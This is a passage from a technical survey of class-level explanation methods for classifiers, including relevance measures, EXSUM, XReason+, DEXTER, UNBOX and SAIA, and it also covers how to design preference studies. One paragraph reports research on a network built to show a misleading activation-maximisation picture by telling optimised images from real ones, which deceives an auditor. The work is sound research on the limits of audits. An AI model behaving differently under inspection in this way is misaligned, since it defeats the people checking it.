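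$$r_K(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\hat{y}(z) = \hat{y}(x) \mid z_K = x_K\big)$$

This is the local relevance of $K$. The global relevance is its average over inputs from the same distribution:

$$R(K) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,r_K(x)\,]$$

In one example, a lender's model rejects an applicant whose income is below its threshold. Income alone is a good local explanation because the model would probably reject most other applicants with that income. Across all applicants, income alone may determine the decision less often, so a better global explanation might combine income with the debt-to-income ratio.

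If half of all pictures show water and half show a long bill, independently, the toy classifier labels three quarters of the pictures "waterbird".

| Features held fixed | Local relevance for a long-billed bird on land | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Water | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Water and bill | 1 | 1 |

For the bird on land, fixing the water feature means keeping water absent. The label then depends on the bill, which is long only half the time, so the local relevance falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The global relevance rises because, in pictures with water, the water determines the label.

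Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that global relevance never falls when a feature is added to the set, whereas local relevance can. This makes it much easier to search for a small set. One can start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the relevance stays above a threshold. When no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either, so the remaining set has no superfluous features. With local relevance, dropping two features together may keep the relevance above the threshold even when dropping either alone does not.

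Finding the smallest possible set is harder. Bassan and colleagues showed that, given a fixed dataset and independent features, a simple greedy search comes within a constant factor of the smallest global set for neural networks and tree ensembles. For the local problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P = NP, even when the dataset has a single point.

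Koriche and Bounia instead fix the number of features at $k$ and look for the most relevant set of that size. They code the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$. If $f_K(x)$ is the average label of inputs that agree with $x$ on $K$, then

$$R(K) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathbb{E}[f_K(x)^2]\big)$$

For the toy classifier with only the water fixed, $f_K$ is 1 in pictures with water and 0 in pictures without, which gives 0.75 as before. The algorithm estimates these quantities by submitting inputs and reading the labels. It discards features with little influence and tries every small combination of the rest. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it returns a set whose relevance is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can take. The corresponding local problem is hard even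 for decision trees.

In tests on nine tabular datasets with up to 20 features each, the algorithm found the best set of features in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy search. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three features were two tests of age and one of prior offences, with a global relevance of 0.862. The formal guarantee was weak at the setting used, $\epsilon = 0.35$, because relevance can only range from 0.5 to 1, but no set the algorithm found had a relevance more than 0.004 below the best. Runs took several hours with about 60 features, so applying the method directly to pixels is infeasible. The method also assumes that features are independent, which is false if waterbirds with long bills are usually on water.

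Averaging over all inputs makes $R(K)$ a global measure. A class-level version, $R_c(K)$, averages $r_K(x)$ only over inputs labelled $c$. If $p_K(x)$ is the probability of label $c$ given the features in $K$, and $q$ is the overall probability of $c$, then for a classifier with two labels

$$R_c(K) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_K(x)^2]}{q}, \qquad R(K) = 1 - 2q + 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_K(x)^2]$$

With two labels, both increase with the same quantity, so the best features for the whole model are also the best for each class. With more than two labels, the best sets can differ. In the toy example, the class-level relevance of water for "waterbird" is 0.83.

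A set of features does not include their values, so a reader who knows that water is highly relevant still can't tell whether it counts for or against "waterbird".

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares strict versions of several explanation problems and finds that global explanations are harder to compute than local ones in some cases, easier in others and equally hard in the rest. Strict global explanations are also less informative. Bassan and colleagues note that a set of features that must determine the label for every input has to include every feature that ever affects the label, which may be all of them.

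### Whether explanations recur across images

We can also count explanations instead of averaging them. In the toy class, two explanations, water alone and the bill alone, cover all 100 photographs, including the 10 birds on land that the average attribution misrepresents.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" to explain how a network labels groups of images. Their method needs access to the network's internals, because it erases selected concepts from the vector that the first part of the network makes from an image, before the rest of the network computes the label. They look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the label when all other concepts are erased, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes it. They then count how often each set occurs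 in a "behaviour", a group of images that share a true label and a predicted label. Pictures of trucks that the network mistakes for cars would form one behaviour, and correctly labelled trucks another. A behaviour is therefore narrower than a predicted class, which includes both correct and mistaken predictions.

To test whether the explanations hold beyond the images that produced them, Canizales and colleagues split a behaviour into two random groups with no images in common. They list the $K$ most frequent explanations in each group, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and compute

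$$\text{Generalizability@}K = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of five that share four explanations score 4/6, or 0.67. Two explanations that differ by a single concept count as different, so lists of longer explanations tend to score lower.

For $K$ from 1 to 5, the most frequent explanations were stable in most of the behaviours tested. In each of the four behaviours examined most closely, at least one way of erasing concepts yielded five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Most of the other explanations applied to only a few images.

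Canizales and colleagues argue that so much overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, since there are thousands of possible explanations. But if the vector for a concept picks out something else, the same wrong explanation will also recur in both groups. For correctly labelled satellite pictures of annual crops, the five explanations with the widest coverage included "fairy" and "coal". The network may be using something odd, or the vectors may not represent the concepts they are named after. A high score would be compatible with either.

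### Two meanings of "model-level"

Jacovi and colleagues object that researchers use "model-level explanation" for two different things. One is an explanation of why training produced this model rather than a different one. The other is a summary of how the finished model behaves on many inputs, where the alternative is the same model with different inputs.

"The classifier responds to water" can mean two things. It might mean that training on pictures of waterbirds on water made the classifier sensitive to water. Testing that would require training another classifier on different pictures. It might also mean that removing water from photographs lowers the "waterbird" score, which anyone with access to the outputs can test. If the training pictures are to blame, the developer could collect more pictures of waterbirds on land. If we know only that removing water lowers the score, we can at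 least avoid relying on the classifier for birds on land.

Jacovi and colleagues are also sceptical of the label "decision-level" for explanations of single predictions. People use explanations to predict what will happen in other cases, so they will tend to read an explanation of one decision as a general rule, whatever its designers intended.

### Generalising from a few explanations

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how badly generalizing from explanations of single samples can mislead. It used SHAP to explain a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In one positive review, "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. These values could lead a reader to conclude that strongly positive words get high attributions and that the classifier ignores words like "for".

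Zhou and colleagues turned the first half of this conclusion into the rule that any word at least as positive as "memorable" has an attribution of 0.48 or more. The rule was correct for only 3.1% of the words it applied to. To make it correct about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which includes almost no effect as well as a very large one. The second half also failed, because over a third of common words such as "the" and "of" had attributions outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

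They score such rules on three measures. Let $u$ be a word in a particular text, $e(u)$ its attribution, $a(u)$ an indicator that equals 1 if the rule applies to $u$, and $b(u)$ the range that the rule predicts.

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr\big(a(u) = 1\big), \qquad \text{validity} = \Pr\big(e(u) \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1\big)$$

The third measure, sharpness, is roughly the probability that the attribution of a randomly chosen word falls outside the predicted range. It penalises rules that are correct only because they are vague. The original "memorable" rule has a sharpness of 99.8%, and the widened one has 28.6%.

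Zhou and colleagues simulated a user who inspects 1, 10 or 30 explained reviews and draws general rules from them. They checked the rules on 1,910 other sentences. Rules from a single example were unreliable. Even with 10 examples, only one of the combinations they tried was correct more than 80% of the time. It was a rule about common words, based on the observed spread of attributions in randomly chosen sentences. Rules based on prior beliefs about how the classifier should work did poorly overall.

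They then spent about three hours writing nine rules with the help of 300 sentences. Together, the rules covered every word and were correct 89.4% of the time on new sentences. But their ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen attribution would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time.

Someone who inspects 10 randomly chosen photographs from the toy class has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of seeing no birds on land, and would then have no reason to doubt that the classifier always needs water. With 30 photographs, the chance falls to 4%. These probabilities don't apply if the photographs are chosen by hand.

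EXSUM's measures concern the attributions, so a rule can have high validity and still describe the classifier wrongly if the attributions are unfaithful. Zhou and colleagues treat the correctness of explanations as a separate problem.

### When a claim carries over

| Starting point | Conclusion | When the inference is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of several inputs | How common a pattern is in the class | The inputs are a random sample of that class, large enough to include its rarer members |
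| Class average | The explanation of one input | The effects are nearly the same throughout the class |
| Condition with precision 1 | The label of one input | The input satisfies the condition |
| Highest-scoring input | What members of the class need | Removing each cue from actual members lowers their scores enough to change the label |
| Typical members | What the classifier responds to | Changing the shared features changes the score |

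A condition with precision below 1 gives only the probability that the classifier will assign the class to an input drawn at random from those that satisfy the condition.

An average can support a conclusion about most of the class even when it doesn't settle any particular case. If no effect is greater than $M$, the share of inputs with an effect above $t$ is at least

$$\frac{\bar{a} - t}{M - t}$$

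for any $t$ below the average $\bar{a}$. For water in the toy class, $\bar{a}$ is 0.673 and $M$ is 0.85. Even without seeing the individual photographs, a reader could work out that removing the water lowers the score by more than 0.3 in at least 68% of them. The true share is 90%.

These conclusions apply to the population they were drawn from. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general limit on simplified explanations when the mix of inputs changes. Li treats the explanation as a simple model and assumes that its average error is within $\epsilon_0$ of the original model's overall, but higher than the original's by at least $\delta$ on some group of inputs. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the inputs now comes from that group and the rest follow the old mix, the explanation's average error exceeds the original model's by at least $\lambda\delta - \epsilon_0$.

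One summary of the toy classifier is "waterbird if and only if there is water". This summary disagrees with the classifier on 10 of the 100 photographs, so $\epsilon_0$ is 0.10, and it is always wrong about long-billed birds on land, so $\delta$ is 1. If half of the new photographs show such birds and the other half follow the original mix, Li's result implies that the summary's error rate is at least 40%, and the actual rate is 55%.

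Changing the mix can also reverse the ranking of average attributions, even when the classifier stays the same. With 10 short-billed birds on water, 20 long-billed birds on water and 70 long-billed birds on land, the averages become 0.163 for water and 0.403 for the bill.

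## How class-level explanations are produced

Researchers produce class-level explanations in two main ways. Some explain many inputs one at a time and summarise the results, which requires a collection of real inputs. Others search for whatever gives the class its highest score, usually by generating images and running the classifier on them. This search doesn't require a collection of real inputs, but its result depends on what the image generator can produce.

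### Pooling important features

XReason is a tool that explains single predictions of boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, adapted it to whole classes. Their version, XReason+, works as follows:

1. Translate the trees into logical formulas, so that each test, such as "feature 1 is above 0.5", becomes a variable that is either true or false.
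2. For each training input that the model assigns to the class, use a solver to find a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.
3. Take the union of these sets.
4. For each feature in the union, collect its values and use clustering to find a typical range.

XReason+ gives its explanation as a list of features with their ranges. It needs both the trees and the training data to produce this list, so it is not a black-box method.

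The solver's guarantee applies to each prediction separately, not to the union. For the toy class of 100 "waterbird" photographs, the union would contain water and the bill, even if only one photograph depended on the bill, because a union includes every feature that appears in at least one explanation. If each range covers only the photographs whose explanation includes that feature, the ranges are "water present" and "long bill", and 80 of the 100 photographs fall outside at least one of them.

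The union can also depend on which explanations the solver returns. In a photograph with both water and a long bill, for example, either feature may guarantee the label, so the solver could return either one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that a single input can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, such as 48,620 with 18 binary features. By contrast, if a set must determine the label for every input, there is only one minimal set, because the features that any two such sets share are also sufficient.

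Jemaa and colleagues tried XReason+ on network traffic, with 18 features and two classes, normal and attack, and used the class-level explanations to detect manipulated inputs. The detector flags an input if its important features are missing from the list for its predicted class or fall outside the ranges. Small alterations changed the model's prediction for 2,821 of 8,853 test samples, and the detector flagged 1,731 of those, or 61%. Without a figure for how many unaltered samples it also flagged, this result is only weak evidence of how well the ranges describe the classes.

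Two other recent methods separate the different patterns within a class. *ProToMEx* (2026) turns each row of a table, together with its predicted label, into a short document and fits a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a typical pattern of feature values, so water and a long bill could appear as separate reasons for the same label. *L2GTX* (2026) clusters explanations of individual time series and selects a limited number of representative examples for each class.

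### Captioning what matters

The features of a table already have names, but segments of a recording do not. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use other models to name them:

1. Divide each clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence some of them at random and run the classifier on the altered clip. Repeat this many times.
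2. Train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the classifier's output from the pattern of silenced segments. Its importance values indicate which moments of the clip mattered.
3. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
4. Have six audio-language models describe the remaining sounds in words.
5. For each of the six, have a language model condense the captions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. The concepts should recur within the class and be absent from the other classes.
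6. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six audio-language models support.

The pipeline needs clips from each class but uses only the classifier's outputs.

To test it, Bolaños and colleagues trained classifiers on data with known spurious cues. They made five pairs of datasets, each with one biased and one clean version. In one pair, for example, every applause clip in the biased dataset also contained laughter, and none in the clean dataset did. They counted a classifier as having learned the shortcut if its recall was significantly lower on clips without the extra sound, and four of the five classifiers met this criterion. Recall fell most, from 0.847 to 0.579, for the classifier trained on sounds of liquid accompanied by women's speech. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs with clocks in the background, showed no significant fall.

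The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". It labelled the fourth, wind behind birdsong, as "Continuous Sound". It listed no clock for the dog classifier, which is a useful control because the clips contained clocks but the classifier had not learned to use them. The absence of "Laughter" from the concepts for the clean applause classifier is weaker evidence, since the clean dataset contained no laughter.

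Requiring captioning models to agree removes some errors, but not those the models share. For the clean applause classifier, four of the six models supported "Beep" and only three supported "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues think the beeps were music that the silencing had cut off abruptly. "Explosion" also passed the vote, apparently because dense applause sounds like an explosion. The vote can also discard a correct answer, as it did with the wind, which one of the six models identified. That model would have found all four shortcuts on its own.

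Two earlier steps also limit what the pipeline can find. A random forest's importance values have no sign, so an important segment may have lowered the score rather than raised it. Because the language model leaves out concepts that occur in other classes, it may drop a spurious cue that two classes share.

### Asking questions of stored explanations

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores sample-level explanations in a database that users can query in plain English, instead of producing one fixed summary. The database covers an image classifier's predictions for photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and living rooms. Each explanation is a minimal set of objects that is sufficient for the label.

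A language model translates the user's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It learned from 24 templates for common questions, such as how often an object occurs in a class or which objects distinguish two classes. GLARE runs the query, and another language model turns the result into a sentence. The user also sees example photographs with the relevant objects highlighted.

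On 500 new questions of familiar kinds, 95.2% of the queries returned the right result, compared with 74.4% for hand-written matching rules. On 300 questions that used unfamiliar wording or needed a new kind of query, the figure fell to 35%, although 99.3% of the queries ran without an error. Most people asking those questions would therefore have received an answer to a different question, with no warning. Vasu and Mangannavar call this "graceful degradation" because the model falls back on the closest query it knows, but an error message would be safer for someone auditing a classifier.

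These percentages measure only how well GLARE translates questions. If the stored explanations are unfaithful to the classifier, a correct query will return a wrong answer.

The wording of the answers can also mislead. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, GLARE returned the answer that sculptures most often appear with walls (80% of the time), followed by sofas (60%). The database records which objects were important to the classifier, but the answer reads like a fact about living rooms. The percentages also come from only 15 photographs, and walls may be just as common in explanations of living rooms without sculptures.

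### Why the search uses an image generator

The simplest form of activation maximisation adjusts a picture's pixels directly. In an example from *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the method starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the "bell pepper" score. The classifier labels the final picture "bell pepper", but people can't recognise anything in it.

Newer methods search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. If $G(p)$ is the picture that the generator draws from a text $p$, and $f_c$ is the score for class $c$, the search becomes

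$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} f_c\big(G(p)\big)$$

The result is a text, which is much easier to interpret than noise. But it is only the best of the texts that the search tries, and which one is best depends on how the generator renders them.

### Searching with gradients

DEXTER starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and repeats four steps:

1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence. A soft prompt steers its choice of words. This is a list of 768 numbers that DEXTER places before the sentence, in the form BERT uses for words.
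2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws a picture from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier scores the picture.
4. DEXTER calculates how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would affect the score, and adjusts the numbers to raise it.

DEXTER updates only the soft prompt. It does this by backpropagating through the classifier, the image generator and BERT, so it needs the classifier's gradients. Choosing a word is a discrete step that would normally block gradients, so DEXTER uses an approximation that selects one word for each blank but still lets gradients through.

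The quantity that DEXTER tries to reduce has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_c\big(G(p)\big) - \sum_{i} \log b_i(y_i)$$

The first part is the activation loss, which falls as the class score rises. It worked badly on its own because the gradient was very weak by the time it reached the soft prompt. The second part gives BERT a more direct signal. For each blank $i$, DEXTER stores the word $y_i$ with the lowest average activation loss so far, and $b_i(y_i)$ is the probability that BERT assigns to that word. Minimising this part makes BERT more likely to choose the word again.

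Carnemolla and colleagues tested the final texts in *DEXTER* by generating 100 pictures from each and counting how many the classifier assigned to the target class. Across 30 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average was 75 with both parts of the loss and 12 with the activation loss alone. Simply putting the class name in the sentence gave 65.

Nearly all of the improvement over the class name came from 15 classes for which earlier researchers had marked the classifier's five main features as spurious. The average for these classes rose from 43 to 63, while the average for the other 15 rose from 86 to 88. This is consistent with DEXTER finding contextual cues that the class name leaves out.

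On Waterbirds, four runs of DEXTER for the "waterbird" class produced the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". For "landbird", they produced "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". None of these words names a bird. A picture of a lake may well contain no bird, so these words suggest that the background alone can produce a high score.

DEXTER can also write a report on a class. It collects 50 generated pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, and a vision-language model captions each one. A language model then reads the captions and describes what the classifier seems to respond to, ending with a verdict on whether the class is biased. The search takes about 10 minutes per class on three high-end GPUs.

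### Searching with scores alone

Instead of following gradients, UNBOX turns each score into written advice and has language models revise the text. Starting from "a picture of a random object", it repeats the following steps:

1. An image generator draws a picture from the current text, and the classifier returns its score $s_t$ for the target class.
2. UNBOX computes the trend $T_t$ and the intensity $I_t$:

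$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\ \tau - s_t)$$

3. It sorts the trend into "up", "down" or "flat" and the intensity into "strong", "moderate" or "micro", and looks up a ready-made instruction for that combination.
4. A feedback agent, which is a language model, reads the text and the instruction and suggests edits.
5. An updating agent, also a language model, applies the edits and returns a new text of at most 20 words.

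Here $\bar{s}_{t-1}$ is a moving average of earlier scores and $\tau$ is a target, which the researchers set at 0.01 for ImageNet classes. Suppose the moving average is 0.001 and the new picture scores 0.004. The trend is then 0.003, which counts as "up", and the intensity is 0.006. These values indicate to the feedback agent that the last change helped and that the text still needs adjusting.

UNBOX also stores its five highest-scoring words. Whenever a text scores at least 0.01, UNBOX splits it into words, discards those without a meaning of their own, such as "the", and scores a picture generated from each remaining word alone. The feedback agent receives the stored words at every step, along with the last ten texts and suggestions, so that it doesn't keep returning to ideas that failed. The search ends when the classifier assigns the target class to ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000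 steps. The explanation is the final list of words.

The store lets UNBOX report several cues for one class. A single text for "dog sled" might describe only huskies, while the store could also hold "snow" and "sled". In the *UNBOX* paper, Carnemolla and colleagues tested the store on ten classes by measuring how close in meaning the words were to the class name. Adding the store raised the similarity from 0.50 to 0.90.

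However, a text can enter the store with a score of only 0.01, ten times what each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would get if the classifier spread its scores evenly. UNBOX also scores each word from a single picture, so a poor word can score well by chance.

Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end GPUs, so a class that uses all 1,000 steps takes more than four hours, compared with 10 minutes for DEXTER.

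UNBOX works poorly when the classifier relies on textures, shapes or other details that are hard to put into words. Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of "howler monkey", a class whose photographs often show dense foliage. Changing the text barely affected the score for this class, and the search went back and forth without settling.

### Comparing the descriptors

The *UNBOX* paper compares its words with those from DEXTER, CLIPDissect and WWW on 30 ImageNet classes, using two classifiers, ResNet50 and a newer type, a vision transformer (ViT). "Label similarity" measures how close the words are in meaning to the class name. "Image match" measures how well they fit real photographs of the class.

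| Method | Access needed | Label similarity, ResNet50 | Label similarity, ViT | Image match, ResNet50 | Image match, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Scores only | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

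UNBOX does well for a method that uses only the classifier's scores. It beats DEXTER in every column and has the highest label similarity on the ViT. Its lead over WWW on ResNet50 is not convincing, because UNBOX's result there had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three runs. WWW matched the photographs better on both classifiers, although it had used those same photographs to find its words.

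The comparison with CLIPDissect and WWW is also somewhat artificial. Both methods name individual neurons, so Carnemolla and colleagues had to build each class description by combining the names of four neurons in the network's second-to-last layer with the name of the class's output neuron. A different way of combining them might have changed the ranking. Label similarity is also a questionable measure of faithfulness, because an accurate description of a classifier that relies on spurious cues may differ greatly from the class name.

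The Waterbirds dataset provides a more practical test. The researchers use the words for each class to guess which training pictures show a bird against an unusual background. They then retrain a classifier to do well on every combination of bird and background, and measure its accuracy on the combination where it performs worst.

| Source of the groups used in retraining | Worst-group accuracy |
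|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% |

The words help, but they only have to be good enough to separate pictures with water from pictures without it. Two methods can both pass this test even if one describes the classifier much more fully. The retraining also uses the dataset, so only the search for words is data-free.

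For this task, UNBOX started from "a picture of a bird" and took its words from captions instead of the store. A vision-language model captioned every high-scoring picture, and UNBOX ranked the captions by frequency. This produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds.

### Which claim each method supports

| Method | Closest class-level claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| XReason+ | A condition that secures the label | The guarantee covers single predictions, not the pooled list |
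| Audio pipeline | An average attribution | It reports recurring sounds without measuring their average effect |
| GLARE | An average attribution | It counts how often an object is important, not how much it changes the score |
| DEXTER | The highest-scoring input | The search covers only what BERT can name and Stable Diffusion can draw |
| UNBOX | The highest-scoring input | The search covers only texts that the language models propose, as the generator draws them |

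Each of GLARE's percentages is the share of image explanations that contain a given object. This is an average, with the object counted as 1 when it is in an image's explanation and 0 otherwise. GLARE can also list the individual conditions, but each came from a single image.

None of these five methods describes typical members of the class. DEXTER's report summarises 50 generated pictures that DEXTER optimised for a high score. L2GTX comes closer, since it selects real examples. The method in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* is a better choice than XReason+ for finding a condition that holds across inputs with a stated probability, but it is too slow for images.

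### What the generator and the language model add

A generated picture usually contains things that are not in its text. If UNBOX tests the word "duck", the generator will probably draw a duck on water, since most photographs of ducks look like that. A high "waterbird" score could then come from the duck, the water or both, and ranking single words cannot show which.

The same problem affects the frequency of "water" in UNBOX's captions for Waterbirds. The word might be common because water raises the classifier's score, or because the generator tends to draw water around waterbirds. A researcher could check by running UNBOX on a second classifier trained on pictures in which birds and backgrounds are unrelated. If "water" were just as frequent there, its frequency would reflect the generator and not the classifier. The *UNBOX* paper reports no such comparison.

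The *DEXTER* paper compares biased and unbiased classifiers. Carnemolla and colleagues trained some to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In the biased training data, men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older one. DEXTER's report on the biased classifier's younger class mentioned men, but only as a "slight focus", after discussing skin tone and idealised facial features, which the researchers had not manipulated. The report on the older class described the pictures as too young and attributed this to social standards of attractiveness. The classifier may respond to young-looking faces in that class, or Stable Diffusion may tend to draw them. The language model couldn't determine which, because it received only captions.

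Carnemolla and colleagues also compared these reports with reports that the same language model wrote from captions of real training images. Similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across the four reports, one for each age group under each classifier. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, since two reports about the same age group in the same format would probably be similar anyway. The researchers also had people rate the reports. In a separate experiment, they added reported cues to the generator's text to see whether more pictures received the target class.

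To test whether a misleading start would affect DEXTER, the first remembered word was set to a wrong one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". Across the 30 classes, the classifier assigned the target class to an average of 77 out of 100 pictures, compared with 75 without the interference. The search therefore does not depend much on its first word. But the test left BERT's vocabulary and Stable Diffusion's tendencies unchanged, so it can't rule out bias from either.

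### From the best picture to ordinary photographs

Activation maximisation searches for cues that produce a very high score for a class, but these cues can be rare among the photographs that the classifier assigns to that class. Papers on the method often describe the result as what the classifier has learned about the class or how it generally reasons, which is more than the search measures.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the picture activation maximisation produces for an output can be very different from what that output responds to in real photographs. They added a small circuit to a network so that one of its outputs responded to feathers in real photographs, while activation maximisation for that output produced a picture of a donut. The circuit worked by distinguishing real photographs from optimised pictures, which it did correctly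 more than 99% of the time. When they altered every class output in this way, the network's accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few people would build such a network except to deceive an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process optimised pictures largely along different paths from real photographs. They proved that activation maximisation can't be guaranteed reliable for a general black box, because the guarantee requires already knowing a lot about the network. Their experiments used pictures that look much less natural than those from DEXTER and UNBOX, so the difference in processing may be smaller for the newer methods. Checking this requires access to the network's internals, which a user of UNBOX doesn't have.

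A more direct way to learn about ordinary photographs is to edit them. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, have a vision-language model propose attributes, use an image editor to add each one to a set of real photographs, and average the resulting scores:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c\big(g(x_i, a)\big)$$

where $g(x_i, a)$ is photograph $x_i$ with attribute $a$ added. With this method they found that a collar makes a pet classifier more likely to choose "dog". The average is a claim about behaviour on many inputs, but it depends heavily on which photographs they are. In the toy class, 90 of the 100 photographs already show water, so adding water raises the mean score by only 0.039. Adding a long bill raises it by 0.063. The bill would therefore rank above the water, even though removing the water lowers the mean score about nine times as much as removing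 the bill.

The edits can also change more than the intended attribute. When Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, the average rating was about 3.2 out of 5.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a language model agent that can run the classifier, look up the highest-scoring images in a fixed collection, and generate or edit pictures. SAIA forms a hypothesis, such as "the classifier recognises teddy bears in educational settings", and tests it by generating new pictures of teddy bears with and without such settings. If the scores of the two groups are too close, it revises the hypothesis and tries again, up to ten times. In the teddy bear example, it found that the high scores came from children interacting with the bear.

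Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA on 130 models that they had built to rely on known attributes. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of agents that did not test their own conclusions. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it generates.

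SAIA also had trouble with classifiers that accept either of two attributes. In a further test with ten models, it found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five that accepted either. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops searching once it finds one. The toy classifier accepts either water or a long bill, so an agent that discovered the water might never test for the bill.

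## Designing a study in which people rank explanations

A preference study ranks explanations, or at least identifies a favourite. The same explanation can win or lose depending on the question, the explanations it is compared with, what participants see on the screen, who the participants are, and which classes and inputs the researchers sample.

### The question

MorphoSHAP computes Shapley values for shapes in an image, such as circles and elongated regions, instead of for patches. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tested the method by showing participants four heat-maps of one photograph and asking, "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" Participants had to judge both clarity and accuracy in a single answer, so if someone found one map clearer and another more accurate, the data don't show how they weighed the two.

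Participants also had little basis for judging accuracy, because they saw the photograph, its correct label and the maps, none of which shows what the classifier used. The instructions told them to choose maps that picked out the relevant pixels without covering too much of the picture. Most people will decide which pixels are relevant by looking for the object, so a map that traces the object will probably seem accurate regardless of what the classifier used.

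Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, tested a module that learns to select the image regions a classifier uses. Participants read that two systems had both labelled a photograph "briard", a breed of dog, and saw the regions on which each system supposedly based its decision. They then chose which system "behaves more reasonably", which meant judging the classifier rather than the explanation. If a classifier recognised briards by the grass they stand on, a faithful heat-map would highlight the grass, and participants would sensibly choose the other system.

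*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked participants, "Which global explanation do you prefer?" It also told them to consider whether the explanation would hold for every member of the class, whether its format suited them, how clearly it conveyed the model's reasoning, and which explanation they would rely on. A single vote therefore mixes judgments about whether an explanation is true with personal taste in format.

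It is safer to ask participants about something they can judge from what is on the screen, such as which explanation was easier to understand. Researchers who also want opinions about accuracy can ask a separate question and supply the evidence needed to answer it.

### The methods compared

In an early large comparison, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 valid responses from 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They compared LIME, SHAP, anchors, gradient-based saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ (which builds a heat-map from a network's late layers) and explanation by example, which shows the training items that the network processed most like the input. Participants saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and picked the one that better explained the prediction.

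| Data | Most preferred method | Share of comparisons won when available |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | Explanation by example | 89.6% |
| Spoken keywords | Explanation by example | 70.9% |
| Heartbeat recordings | Explanation by example | 84.8% |
| Tweets | LIME | 70.4% |

These shares depend on which methods are compared. The audio and heartbeat comparisons left out LIME and anchors because they were hard to adapt, so examples were compared only with methods that highlight parts of a waveform. Most people can't read a heartbeat trace, with or without highlighting, so they may have chosen examples mainly because the highlighted traces were hard to understand.

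Jeyakumar's team tuned every method to show it at its best, and picked the version of SHAP that seemed to give the best explanations. This protected each method from a bad configuration, but the researchers' own preferences also affected which explanations people voted on. They could instead have fixed a tuning rule in advance, such as allowing every method the same number of classifier runs.

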